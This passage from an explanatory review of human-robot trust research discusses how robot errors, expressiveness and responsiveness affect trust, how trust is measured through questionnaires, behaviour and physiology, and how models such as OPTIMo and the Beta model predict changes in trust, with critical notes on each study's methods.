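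These averages give little information about how people react when an expressive robot makes a mistake. They might forgive it, as they would a friend, or judge it more harshly. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 50 men who each sat face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a motionless Pepper that spoke the same words. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

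Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the sessions, which lasted about two and a half hours. Each man had three interactions with the robot, and each interaction had three parts:

1. They chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel, music or food.
2. The man imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. Pepper argued for one he hadn't picked, and he could change his mind.
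3. He ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise the ranking.

The first two interactions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

The researchers surveyed each man's trust after every interaction and used video to count how often he changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. A forehead sensor tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain, an indirect sign of activity there. The researchers also took saliva samples at three points in the session to measure oxytocin, a hormone that other research links with bonding between people.

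Errors lowered reported trust in both the polite, expressive Pepper and the motionless one, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. The expressive robot's errors also increased activity in two brain regions, one that helps people notice broken expectations and one that helps them infer what others intend. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this pattern. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this difference to mean that people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as rudeness and the motionless robot's as malfunctions. That is plausible, but activity in these regions can't establish on its own what a person was thinking.

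The oxytocin result is more speculative. In exploratory analyses, the men whose two brain regions worked more closely together during the expressive robot's errors had higher oxytocin. Men with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less took less of its advice. The researchers suggest that oxytocin was a sign of vigilance, but they did not change anyone's oxytocin, so these are only correlations among about 25 men. The errors also came at the end of a long session. Further analyses that varied the order gave results in the same direction, but with only weak support for the pattern.

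Accounts of the study differ on whether people lost more trust when the robot that made errors was expressive. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Four of the researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), are more cautious in the text of *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* than in its headline. They write that errors damaged trust and influence in both groups, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. On that account, the study shows that people react differently to an expressive robot's errors, but leaves open whether they lose more trust overall.

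The fall in trust may not have been a bad thing. A man who stops taking advice from a robot that has begun to argue illogically is adjusting his trust sensibly. But the robot's errors mixed bad reasoning with rudeness, so the experiment can't separate a sensible response to the reasoning from annoyance at the rudeness. A robot that interrupts people but reasons soundly would be a better test of whether rudeness reduces trust that a robot deserves. All the participants were young men, and Ayaz and colleagues want to repeat the work with women, other cultures and other robots, and to see whether an apology helps.

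### Encouragement from a robot that works alone

A hidden operator controlled Pepper, so it made only scripted errors. Autonomous robots mishear people at awkward moments. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a pilot study with Misty-II, a small mobile robot that handled the whole conversation without human help. Participants at Laurentian University in Canada worked with it to find a missing robot called Atlas.

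They first had five minutes to identify a thief among 24 suspects. Misty knew who the thief was but could answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the suspect wore a hat. They then had ten minutes to work out Atlas's location from technical logs. Misty didn't know the location and could offer only general advice.

Some participants worked with a neutral Misty that answered questions and occasionally mentioned that it was ready for the next one. Others worked with a responsive Misty that offered help when they seemed stuck, acknowledged frustration and encouraged them. Heron and Lau left five of the 29 sessions out of their main analysis because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of the exchanges. The remaining 24 produced these averages, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100:

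| | Neutral (10 people) | Responsive (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as felt during the interaction | 39 | 67 |
| Trust as a judgement of the robot's performance | 59 | 77 |
| Exchanges in which the robot gave helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| People who identified the thief | 3 | 9 |
| Overall accuracy on the tasks | 60% | 66% |

People trusted the responsive robot much more, although overall accuracy hardly differed. Heron and Lau conclude that the quality of the interaction shaped trust more than success at the task did. But the table shows that the responsive robot also gave more useful guidance, and that its partners caught the thief twice as often, though this last difference could be chance in so small a group. People may have trusted it more partly because it was more helpful.

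The size of the effect is also uncertain. With failed conversations left out, the estimated advantage was about 15 points on the first trust measure and 13 on the second, after adjusting for people's earlier attitudes toward robots and whether English was their first language. With all 29 sessions included, both estimates fell to about 7 points, and the data were compatible with no effect. Leaving out failed conversations makes sense for studying responsiveness, since a robot can't respond to words it can't make out, but people who buy such a robot would experience those failures too. Assignment was also only partly random, because replacements for people who didn't turn up took the next free slot.

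The Pepper and Misty studies don't conflict, because they involve different behaviors. Pepper's lively gestures did nothing to preserve trust once the robot talked nonsense. Misty's timely help and encouragement went with higher trust while the robot could follow the conversation, but this advantage seemed to shrink as misunderstandings became more frequent.

Higher trust was not necessarily better placed, however. Misty had no special knowledge of where Atlas was. If its encouragement led people to trust its advice on the logs more than that advice deserved, their trust in the neutral robot may have been better calibrated. Heron and Lau related trust to misunderstandings and task accuracy, but they didn't test whether people's trust in Misty's advice matched its quality.

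### What this means a robot should track

The robot needs a record of which of its attempts the person saw, in what order, on which task, and how bad any failures were. It should also allow for whatever shaped the person's trust before it arrived. The person may have heard that this model breaks things, may dislike robots in general, or may have just spent an hour with a different robot that gave excellent advice.

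A robot that talks should keep track of how often it fails to understand its partner. Speech software can flag garbled input as it happens, without modeling what the person is thinking. The robot should also record how it treats its partner separately from how well it does the task. If a partner's trust rises after ten minutes of encouragement and no completed work, the robot should not take that as evidence that the partner understands its abilities any better.

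The kind of request also matters. Visitors in the faulty robot's house were more willing to do things that could be undone, so a robot that has seen someone comply with a harmless request can't assume they will comply with a permanent one.

Urgency can make people's behaviour independent of their trust. If people with high and low trust are equally likely to follow a robot through smoke, the robot shouldn't change its estimate of someone's trust when it sees them follow. A guide robot with a navigation fault therefore can't rely on people to remember its earlier mistakes and ignore its directions, so it has to detect the fault and stop pointing.

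## How can a robot tell how much a person trusts it?

A robot can estimate trust from what people say about it, what they do around it and how their bodies react. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes these as the three usual types of trust measures. They differ in what they capture and in how soon the robot can use them.

| Evidence | What it captures | How fast it arrives | What else affects it |
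|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | The attitude, as the person describes it | Usually once, after the task | Politeness, memory, questions that don't fit the robot |
| Behaviour | Reliance, and trust only indirectly | Within seconds, if the person has a choice to make | Workload, boredom, risk, habit |
| Physiology | Attention and bodily arousal | Continuously | Effort, danger, movement, room temperature |

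### Asking the person

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on whether eerily humanlike agents lose people's trust, found 46 studies that relied entirely on self-report and seven that also recorded decisions or actions. In another review, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% of the studies used questions the researchers wrote themselves, 20.6% used validated scales and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. Surveys that people fill in afterwards miss changes in trust during the interaction and may not match what people do, according to a 2025 systematic review by Campagna and Rehm cited in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*.

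One of the shortest scales comes from Muir's research on people supervising a simulated industrial process. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) adapts its four questions to robots. They ask people to rate:

1. how easily they can tell what the robot will do next
2. how dependable it is at its work
3. how confident they are that it would manage if something similar came up later
4. their trust in it as a whole.

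After each of ten rounds, participants answered four questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and their score was the average answer divided by 10. Someone who finds a robot erratic but effective might answer 4, 8, 7 and 7, while someone who finds it predictable but less capable might answer 9, 6, 5 and 6, and both would score 0.65.

On Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will be dependable, unresponsive, friendly and so on. The full version has 40 items and the short one has 14. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) notes that Schaefer's paper on the scale does not define trust. Still, percentages make it easy to check calibration, because researchers can compare the success rate someone expects with the robot's actual one, though they can't do this for items like "friendly".

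Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morals. People rate how well each of 20 words describes the robot. Performance trust covers reliability ("dependable") and competence ("skilled"). Moral trust covers ethics ("principled"), transparency ("sincere") and benevolence ("considerate"). *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20 words.

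In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly after a small humanoid robot violated people's trust, but performance trust showed no significant drop. An overall score would have hidden that difference. Technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, though, so performance trust may have fallen too. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises the concern that the MDMT may not work as reliably when people deal with a real robot, because its developers tested it online with people who read sentences about one.

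### When the questions don't fit the robot

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) examined whether people think such words apply to robots. They retold Robinette's evacuation experiment to 78 people online, who could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general. On average, people marked 34% of the sincerity and ethics items from an earlier version of the MDMT as inapplicable to robots in general, against 7% of its capability and reliability items. Nearly half said "principled" did not apply. People found Schaefer's items more applicable to robots in general, but marked 15% of them as inapplicable to this particular robot, which could not talk.

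These judgements depended on the robot used as an example. In a second study, 126 people read about either the evacuation robot or a humanoid that promised not to immobilise them in a computer game, broke the promise and apologised. People who read about the evacuation robot marked 19% of the sincerity and ethics items as inapplicable to robots in general, compared with 4% among those who read about the humanoid.

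Removing the "not applicable" options hardly changed the average trust scores, but it made individual answers harder to interpret. People gave ill-fitting items more middle ratings and, on Schaefer's scale, more ratings of 0%. A person who answers 0% for "communicates with people" may mean only that the question makes no sense for a silent robot arm. If the robot counts this as distrust, it will try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues would keep the contested items because they show how people think about a robot's character, but would let people answer "not applicable" or "not enough information".

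Two established scales can also produce different trust scores for the same session. The average trust score for Heron and Lau's neutral Misty was 20 points higher on Schaefer's scale than on a scale for industrial robots, which includes items such as whether the robot's movements make people uneasy. A robot that used a single trust score would start from quite different estimates depending on which scale its designers chose.

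A robot could ask people about their trust more often if it asked fewer questions each time. In a simulated Covid-19 triage, *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) found that one question detected clear breaks in trust about as well as the MDMT and another long questionnaire. A kitchen robot could ask that question between tasks, but even one question would not suit a firefighter in a burning building. For high-risk missions, *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) recommends surveying people beforehand and relying on less intrusive measures during the mission.

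### Watching what the person does

A robot can use a person's behaviour as evidence of trust while there is still time to respond. This evidence is hard to interpret because people do the same thing for different reasons.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in | Low trust | The person is bored, or wants to do it themselves |
| Watching the robot | Low trust | The robot is interesting, or there is nothing else to do |
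| Following its advice | High trust | The person is being polite, or has no better idea |
| Standing close | High trust | The room is small, or the person wants to be ready to grab the glass |
| Moving in step with it | High trust | The task sets the pace for both |

A robot that ignores workload, for example, can overestimate how much a busy person trusts it. In the first section's example, the arm's estimate of the probability that its partner had high trust rose from 50% to 73% when the partner let it handle a wine glass without stepping in. Suppose that busy people rarely step in, whatever they think of the arm, so that 95% of those with high trust and 85% of those with low trust let it continue. If the arm knows its partner is busy, the same behaviour should raise its estimate only to 53%. If it treats busy and free as equally likely, the estimate should rise to 60%.

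Following a robot's advice is also an unreliable sign of trust. *Common (good) practices measuring trust in HRI* (2023) lists complying with a robot's suggestions and telling it secrets among the signs of trust that researchers have used successfully. But the visitors in Salem's study mostly complied with a faulty robot that they rated as less trustworthy, so a robot that measured only compliance would have missed their doubts.

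Distance and movement are easier to record without interrupting anyone. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015) found that the few studies combining questionnaires with objective measures mostly recorded how far people stayed from the robot. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two mobile robots in a space of about 200 square metres. An ultrasound system tracked everyone's movements, and participants completed Schaefer's questionnaire before and after the mission. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communication with the robots.

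Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that losing trust made people less able to coordinate with the robot, and that moving in step may also build trust. The correlation fits either explanation, and the interruption could also have disrupted people's movements directly. Interviews showed that distance is hard to interpret, because a robot that stayed nearby could come to seem "part of the team" but made people more frustrated if it didn't respond.

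### Predicting trust from movement

Researchers can train software to learn how behaviour relates to trust, instead of deciding in advance what each behaviour means. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, published in January 2026, did this for a chemical-mixing task. A participant held a beaker steady while a robot arm brought a second beaker and poured its contents into the first. The researchers told participants that the chemicals were hazardous, but used coarse salt.

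The 14 participants were students and staff at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia. Each completed 16 rounds while the arm varied how fast it moved, how far it stayed from their body and how high it poured. After every round from the second onward, they chose whether the latest motion or their favourite so far better promoted trust. This gave 15 choices per person, or 210 in total.

Motion sensors and the robot's own records supplied the features for predicting these choices:

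- how much the person faced the task area or the end of the arm, judged from the direction of their head
- how far their head moved from its starting position
- how closely the speed of their hand matched the arm's
- the delay between the arm starting to move and the person starting to move
- how smoothly the arm moved and how sharply its path curved.

The researchers dropped the measure of attention to the end of the arm because it overlapped with attention to the task. They combined three standard classifiers, which predicted the preferred motion with 84.07% accuracy. The area under the curve was 0.90, so given one case where the person preferred the new motion and one where they didn't, the software would rank the first higher about 90% of the time.

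These figures do not show that the method would work with a new person. The researchers added 630 artificial examples to the 210 real ones, drawing each feature at random from a bell curve fitted to the real data. Each artificial example took the majority label of its five nearest real examples. They then added more to balance the two classes, and split the set into training and test portions. At least three-quarters of the examples were therefore artificial, and the real examples that determined their labels could be in the other portion. One of the three classifiers also predicts labels from nearest neighbours, so it had an advantage on this test. The researchers report no test on people whose data was not used in training.

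Reaction time was the most influential feature, but it may partly reflect the arm's speed. The researchers divided each delay by the duration of the arm's movement, so the same one-second delay counts as 0.2 when the movement takes five seconds and 0.1 when it takes ten.

Attention to the task came second, and what it indicated varied from person to person. One participant tended to prefer the new motion when paying more attention, and another when paying less. A robot that applied the first person's pattern to the second would adjust its movements in the wrong direction. To avoid this, it would need some answers from each new partner before it could interpret their behaviour.

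### Signals from the body

Physiological sensors can record changes that people may not notice or report. In *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (Green and Iqbal, 2025), 30 people supervised a robot arm that stacked blocks representing sandwich ingredients. They also had word searches to complete and believed a $5 bonus depended on both jobs. For half of them, the robot put an ingredient in the wrong place in the last two of its four sandwiches.

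A wristband measured pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Eye-tracking glasses recorded gaze, and a camera recorded facial expressions. After each four-minute sandwich-making task, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on Muir's scale. The study then tested how well six types of classifier could predict the rating from 30-second clips of the recordings.

| Signals | Accuracy of the best classifier |
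|---|---|
| Pulse | 55% |
| Facial expression | 58% |
| Skin temperature | 65% |
| Skin conductance | 68% |
| Gaze | 73% |
| Skin conductance and temperature | 92.5% |
| Pulse, skin conductance, temperature and gaze | 97.5% |
| All five | 87% |

Gaze was probably the best single signal because people who trusted the robot could spend more time on their word searches. The ratings were unevenly spread, so the weakest results may be little better than always guessing the most common rating.

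The highest figures need more caution. A new clip began every ten seconds, so neighbouring clips shared 20 seconds of data. Each sandwich produced about 22 clips with the same rating, and the experiment produced only 120 ratings. Green and Iqbal repeatedly trained the software on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest (ten-fold cross-validation), but they do not report keeping each person's clips together. If they divided the clips at random, the software could score well by matching a test clip to training clips from the same session and repeating their rating.

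The results fit that explanation. Skin temperature and conductance are weak separately, but together they could identify a session well. The classifiers that can memorise detailed combinations did best, while two simpler methods never exceeded 64%. Another possible explanation, which Green and Iqbal suggest, is that the signals complement each other. Testing the classifiers on people left out of training would help settle which explanation is right.

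Brain signals are also hard to interpret. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* recorded brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye movements from 50 people playing a game with a robot, to separate the trust they brought with them from the trust they learned. In the Pepper study, people's brain activity differed depending on whether the robot making errors was expressive or motionless, but this doesn't measure how much someone trusts the robot. Webb and Hunt discuss heart rate both as a possible sign of trust and as a sign of danger in the environment, and a robot can't tell from a racing pulse alone which it has detected. They also consider such sensors unlikely to be available when a team forms in an emergency.

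### No true score to check against

No instrument measures trust directly, so researchers check their estimates against some other sign of it. Green and Iqbal's 97.5% is agreement with questionnaire ratings, and the chemical-mixing study's 84% is agreement with choices between two motions. Someone who distrusts both motions might still choose the slower one. The two percentages can't show which method measures trust better, and Rezaei Khavas and colleagues point out that the field has no common scale for judging how accurate its trust models are.

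*Trust in Language Grounding* (2022) acknowledges that using questionnaires means assuming the reported score equals the true one. If people answer out of politeness, software trained on their answers will learn to predict the polite answer. Errors in the reported scores also limit what an accuracy figure can show, because accuracy is measured against those scores. Suppose each person's trust is either high or low, and people's answers are right 85% of the time. A perfect trust detector would agree with those answers only 85% of the time. Software that agreed with them 97.5% of the time would be right about trust between 82.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on whether its disagreements corrected wrong answers or contradicted right ones.

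Researchers can still test an estimate of trust indirectly. They can make the robot less reliable and see whether the estimate falls, though a person who hasn't noticed the change has no reason to lose trust. They can also test whether the estimate predicts what the person does next, such as stopping the arm at the wine glass. This result is clear because researchers can see whether the person intervenes. Models such as OPTIMo, which infer trust over time, use interventions as evidence.

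If a robot arm only has to determine whether it can finish reaching for a glass, predicting whether its partner will intervene may be enough. To correct overtrust, it must also determine why a partner doesn't intervene, because they may trust the arm or may just be holding a pan and have no hand free. The arm could ask, or wait to see whether the partner intervenes when it reaches for the next glass, after they have put down the pan.

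## How can a robot predict changes in trust?

To predict changes in trust, a robot needs a model of trust dynamics, a rule for how trust changes from one interaction to the next. After dropping a glass, for example, a robot arm can enter the drop into the model and get an updated estimate of its partner's trust, which lets it act before the partner's next move. It later corrects the estimate from what the partner says or does.

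### From a juice plant to a drone

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an early model based on a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. People ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation. Without its random noise, it is:

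trust now = a × trust before + b × performance now + c × performance before + d × fault now + e × fault before

Performance is the plant's output divided by its input, and the letters are weights estimated from the ratings. Because some of the earlier trust carries over, one fault affects several later ratings. If 60% carries over and we ignore the last term, a fault that lowers trust by 2 points leaves it 1.2 points lower on the next trial and 0.7 points lower on the one after. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found this kind of lasting effect even when a fault was brief.

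Lee also modelled how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. Trust, confidence in running the plant by hand and each person's bias together explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use. A robot therefore needs to know how confident its partner is in doing the job themselves, as well as how much they trust it, to predict how much they will rely on it.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the equation explains why the terms should simply add up, and that it applies only where someone has defined performance and faults. It also makes no use of what the person does between ratings. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek addressed this in 2015 with OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which treats trust as a hidden state. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes tests in which people supervised a simulated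 drone as it followed coastlines, highways and forest paths. They could take over the steering with a gamepad. Every three seconds, OPTIMo used whatever it had of the following evidence:

- how often the drone's vision software had failed to find an edge to follow
- whether the person was steering
- whether they had a reason to steer that had nothing to do with trust, such as switching to a new target
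- any button press to report that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same
- any rating of overall trust, which people gave between sessions.

OPTIMo updates its estimate of trust much as Chen and colleagues' planner does, but its scale, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust), has 300 levels instead of seven. If someone takes the controls for no outside reason, OPTIMo lowers the probability of the trust levels at which that person rarely intervenes.

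Xu fitted the model to each person separately. For one participant, the fitted weights imply these changes in trust:

| Drone's last two three-second steps | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Worked, worked | +0.0064 |
| Worked, failed | −0.0118 |
| Failed, failed | −0.0089 |
| Failed, worked | +0.0093 |

At these rates, a 30-second failure lowers trust by about 0.09, and the drone needs about 42 seconds of good flying to recover the loss. The same participant was almost certain to intervene whenever trust stood at 0.8. Although that score seems high, it is below this person's tipping point, which is about 0.84 based on the weights. A robot that used one threshold for everybody would miss the warning that a score of 0.8 gives for this person.

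To test OPTIMo, Xu fitted it to the first five sessions of each of 21 people and predicted their trust ratings in the next five. The typical error was 0.16 with updates every three seconds and 0.12 with one update per session. A version of Lee and Moray's equation fitted to everyone at once did about as well, at 0.14, but it needed an outside measure of how often the drone had lost its target, which a working robot usually lacks. The equation's error was 0.32 when it was fitted to each person without that measure. The correlation between OPTIMo's predictions and the ratings was statistically significant for only a third of participants, although significance is hard to reach with five ratings per person.

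### The Beta model

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) predict a person's trust using only the robot's record of successes and failures and the person's occasional trust ratings. They designed their model to reproduce three earlier findings: present trust depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience.

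The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, alpha and beta, set its shape. Alpha works like a store of good experience and beta like a store of bad experience, and the predicted trust is the distribution's average:

trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success gain, to alpha. Each failure adds the failure gain to beta. Suppose alpha is 100, beta is 50, and the gains are the ones Guo and Yang use in an illustration, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure.

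| | Alpha | Beta | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| After a success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| After a failure | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

The failure lowers trust about four times as much as the success raises it, and the robot needs five successes in a row to bring trust from 0.50 back to 0.67. With ten times as much experience and the same initial trust (alpha 1,000 and beta 500), a failure lowers trust only to 0.65. A success can also change trust more than a failure does. If alpha is 20 and beta is 130, trust is 0.13, and a success raises it by 0.10 while a failure lowers it by 0.03.

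The model also helps explain why early failures in Desai's experiment lowered trust during the run but had no visible effect on the final questionnaire. Suppose two people start with trust at 0.67, and each watches an arm try to move ten glasses and drop one. Over the ten attempts, trust averages 0.64 for the person who sees the first glass dropped and 0.79 for the person who sees the last one dropped. Both finish at 0.74, because the final values of alpha and beta depend on the number of failures and not on their timing. For the same reason, the model can't reproduce the finding that people whose latest memory of a robot is a failure trust its competence less.

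### Where trust settles

The formula also shows where trust ends up after long experience. Suppose a robot succeeds at a fixed rate *r*. After *n* attempts it has succeeded about *rn* times and failed about (1 − *r*)*n* times, so:

trust = (alpha + *rn* × success gain) / (alpha + beta + *rn* × success gain + (1 − *r*)*n* × failure gain)

Here alpha and beta are the starting values. As *n* grows they become negligible, and *n* cancels:

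long-run trust = *r* × success gain / (*r* × success gain + (1 − *r*) × failure gain)

For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, with gains of 20 and 50, this is 18 / (18 + 5), or about 0.78.

| Robot's success rate | Long-run trust |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.48 |
| 85% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.98 |

If trust means the success rate a person expects, this person undertrusts every robot in the table, and more experience will not correct that. In this model, experience brings trust in line with an imperfect robot's actual success rate only when the two gains are equal. Someone with the gains reversed would overtrust the 90% robot, with trust settling at 0.96.

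The error can affect what people do. Under the scoring in the first section, letting the arm move a wine glass is the better choice when it succeeds more than 75% of the time. An arm that succeeds 85% of the time would gain 1.2 points per glass on average, but a person whose trust has settled at 0.69 would keep taking the glass from it. People may not use a trust scale to predict success, though, so a steady rating of 0.78 does not prove that someone expects 22 failures in 100.

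### How well the Beta model predicts

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people and four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones and checked their pictures for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones also issued alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Everyone completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each.

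To predict one person's ratings, the researchers estimated typical starting values and gains from the other 38 people. They adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings, then gave the model one new rating every ten trials. The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

However, Guo and Yang had modified both rivals to use only the robot's performance history, which removed OPTIMo's evidence about when people intervene. The comparison shows that the Beta model makes better use of a performance record, but it doesn't show how the Beta model would compare with the unmodified OPTIMo. It also omits the simplest method, which is to assume that a person's trust still equals their last rating. Most people's ratings stabilized during the experiment, so that method might have done well.

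Predictions got worse as ratings became rarer:

| Trials between ratings | Average error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 0.085 |

Widening the gap from 10 trials to 25 raised the error by less than a fifth. Guo and Yang consider 25 too wide, but it may be acceptable when the partner is busy. Extending the initial run of ratings from 10 trials to 40 reduced the error only slightly, to 0.068.

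The averages hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted participants by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted them, and found three types:

- **Bayesian decision makers**, the majority, adjusted their trust to the drones' performance and then settled down, as the model assumes.
- **Oscillators** gave ratings that swung widely throughout.
- **Disbelievers** reported very low trust almost all the time.

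The "oscillators" may be people whose trust depended on something the model leaves out, such as how busy they were, rather than a personality type. Disbelievers are a more practical problem, because a run of successes probably won't win them over. A robot should therefore check early whether its successes have any effect on a person's trust.

### When the robot changes task

Every trial in the drone experiment involved the same task, but when a robot changes tasks, its partner has to guess how well success at one predicts success at the other. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) measured how people make that guess. Its 32 participants dealt with a real robot that fetched objects and moved around a mock apartment, and with a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through traffic.

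Participants sorted 12 tasks for each machine by type and difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do three of them. After watching it succeed or fail at two other tasks, they rated the same three again. Trust carried over mainly between similar tasks. For the household robot, ratings for a task of the same type differed from those for the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. But watching the robot handle objects still slightly changed people's trust in its navigation.

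Difficulty also mattered. People who saw the car succeed at a hard task readily trusted it with easier ones, but those who saw it succeed at an easy task were less ready to trust it with harder ones. The gap in trust was 1.25 points in the first case and 2.43 in the second. Failure seemed to have the opposite pattern, with doubts spreading more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

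These findings are evidence against using one trust score for everything a robot does. Participants also answered Muir's general trust questionnaire, and their scores correlated at about 0.93 with their trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as the ones they had watched. For tasks of a different type, the correlation fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. A general score therefore accounts for most of the variation in trust for similar tasks, but only about a quarter to a third for tasks of a different type.

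Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function that gives a value for each task. They turn a short description, such as "pick and place a glass cup", into a list of numbers that captures how English speakers use the words. Software learns to place the tasks on a map where those that people trust alike lie close together. In one version of the model, what a person learns from one task affects another according to:

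similarity = exp(−distance²)

Tasks at the same point have a similarity of 1, tasks one unit apart 0.37, and tasks two units apart 0.02. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why success on a hard task raises trust in the robot on an easy one more than the reverse. To account for this, the model starts with a few imaginary past observations, which represent what the average person already expects the robot to find easy or hard.

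They compared their best all-round model, which combines Bayesian updating with a neural network, to two others. One represents trust as a single number and updates it in a similar way to OPTIMo, and the other assumes that trust never changes. The table gives each model's average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model had not seen before | Trust by task | Single number | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
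| New people, household robot | 0.158 | 0.182 | 0.249 |
| New people, car | 0.172 | 0.208 | 0.266 |
| New task, household robot | 0.156 | 0.195 | 0.273 |
| New task, car | 0.163 | 0.222 | 0.284 |

Modelling each task separately helps most when the task is new. The gain is moderate, and relying on word descriptions of tasks can produce wrong predictions. After a robot avoids obstacles but fails to pick up a lemon, the model puts a person's trust that the robot can pick up a banana at 0.61 and that it can go to the table at 0.86. Both estimates are plausible, but the model also puts trust that the robot can "navigate to the moon" at 0.83, because the description resembles those of other navigation tasks. Each participant also saw only two demonstrations per machine, either both successes or both failures, so the study cannot show how people combine successes and failures across many tasks.

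### Separate rules for good and bad performance

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise between fitting a model to each person and using one model for everyone. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. A wider formation covered ground faster but detected survivors less reliably. Participants chose the width while also doing subtractions, and pressed a button to raise or lower their trust score by five points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

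A search doesn't divide neatly into successes and failures, so the model compares the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with a baseline from the session so far. It uses one equation when the rate is above the baseline and another when it is below, so trust can fall at a different speed than it rises.

The researchers then grouped people by how strongly trust carried over from moment to moment under each equation. About 59% were "ambivalent", whose trust carried over about equally under both. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", slow to lose trust and quick to regain it. The ambivalent group's trust was still nearly three times as sensitive to changes in performance below the baseline as above it.

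The pessimistic group is harder to interpret. Its fitted weights on performance are negative, so in the model better searching lowers these people's trust. Their trust seems more likely to have depended on something other than the rate of finding survivors, such as how the formation moved.

Grouping people could save a robot time with a new partner, since deciding which of three patterns someone fits should take fewer reports than fitting an individual model. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to one session and tested them on the next. All three group models had a smaller worst-case error than the model for the whole population. The models for pessimists and optimists even beat the individual models, which the researchers think had fitted quirks of the first session. But the worst-case error tends to be smaller in a small group, and there were about four optimists. The researchers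 also used a full session of frequent reports to assign people to groups, so they haven't yet shown how few reports a robot would need to assign a new person.

### Worn grippers, unseen failures and single scores

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues note that most trust models suit only one kind of robot or one form of interaction. The models here also share some assumptions that would often not hold for a robot in actual use.

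Guo and Yang assume that a robot's reliability never changes. Suppose the arm with gains of 20 and 50 succeeds at 90 of its first 100 attempts, bringing predicted trust to 0.78. Its gripper then wears smooth, and it drops ten of the next 20 glasses. Predicted trust falls only to 0.67 because the earlier successes still count in full, although it would eventually settle at 0.29 if the arm kept dropping half the glasses. A person who watched those ten glasses break would probably lose trust much faster, so the arm would overestimate their trust. The robot could shrink alpha and beta slightly before each update, so that old evidence fades and recent failures count for more, as they seem to in people's memories.

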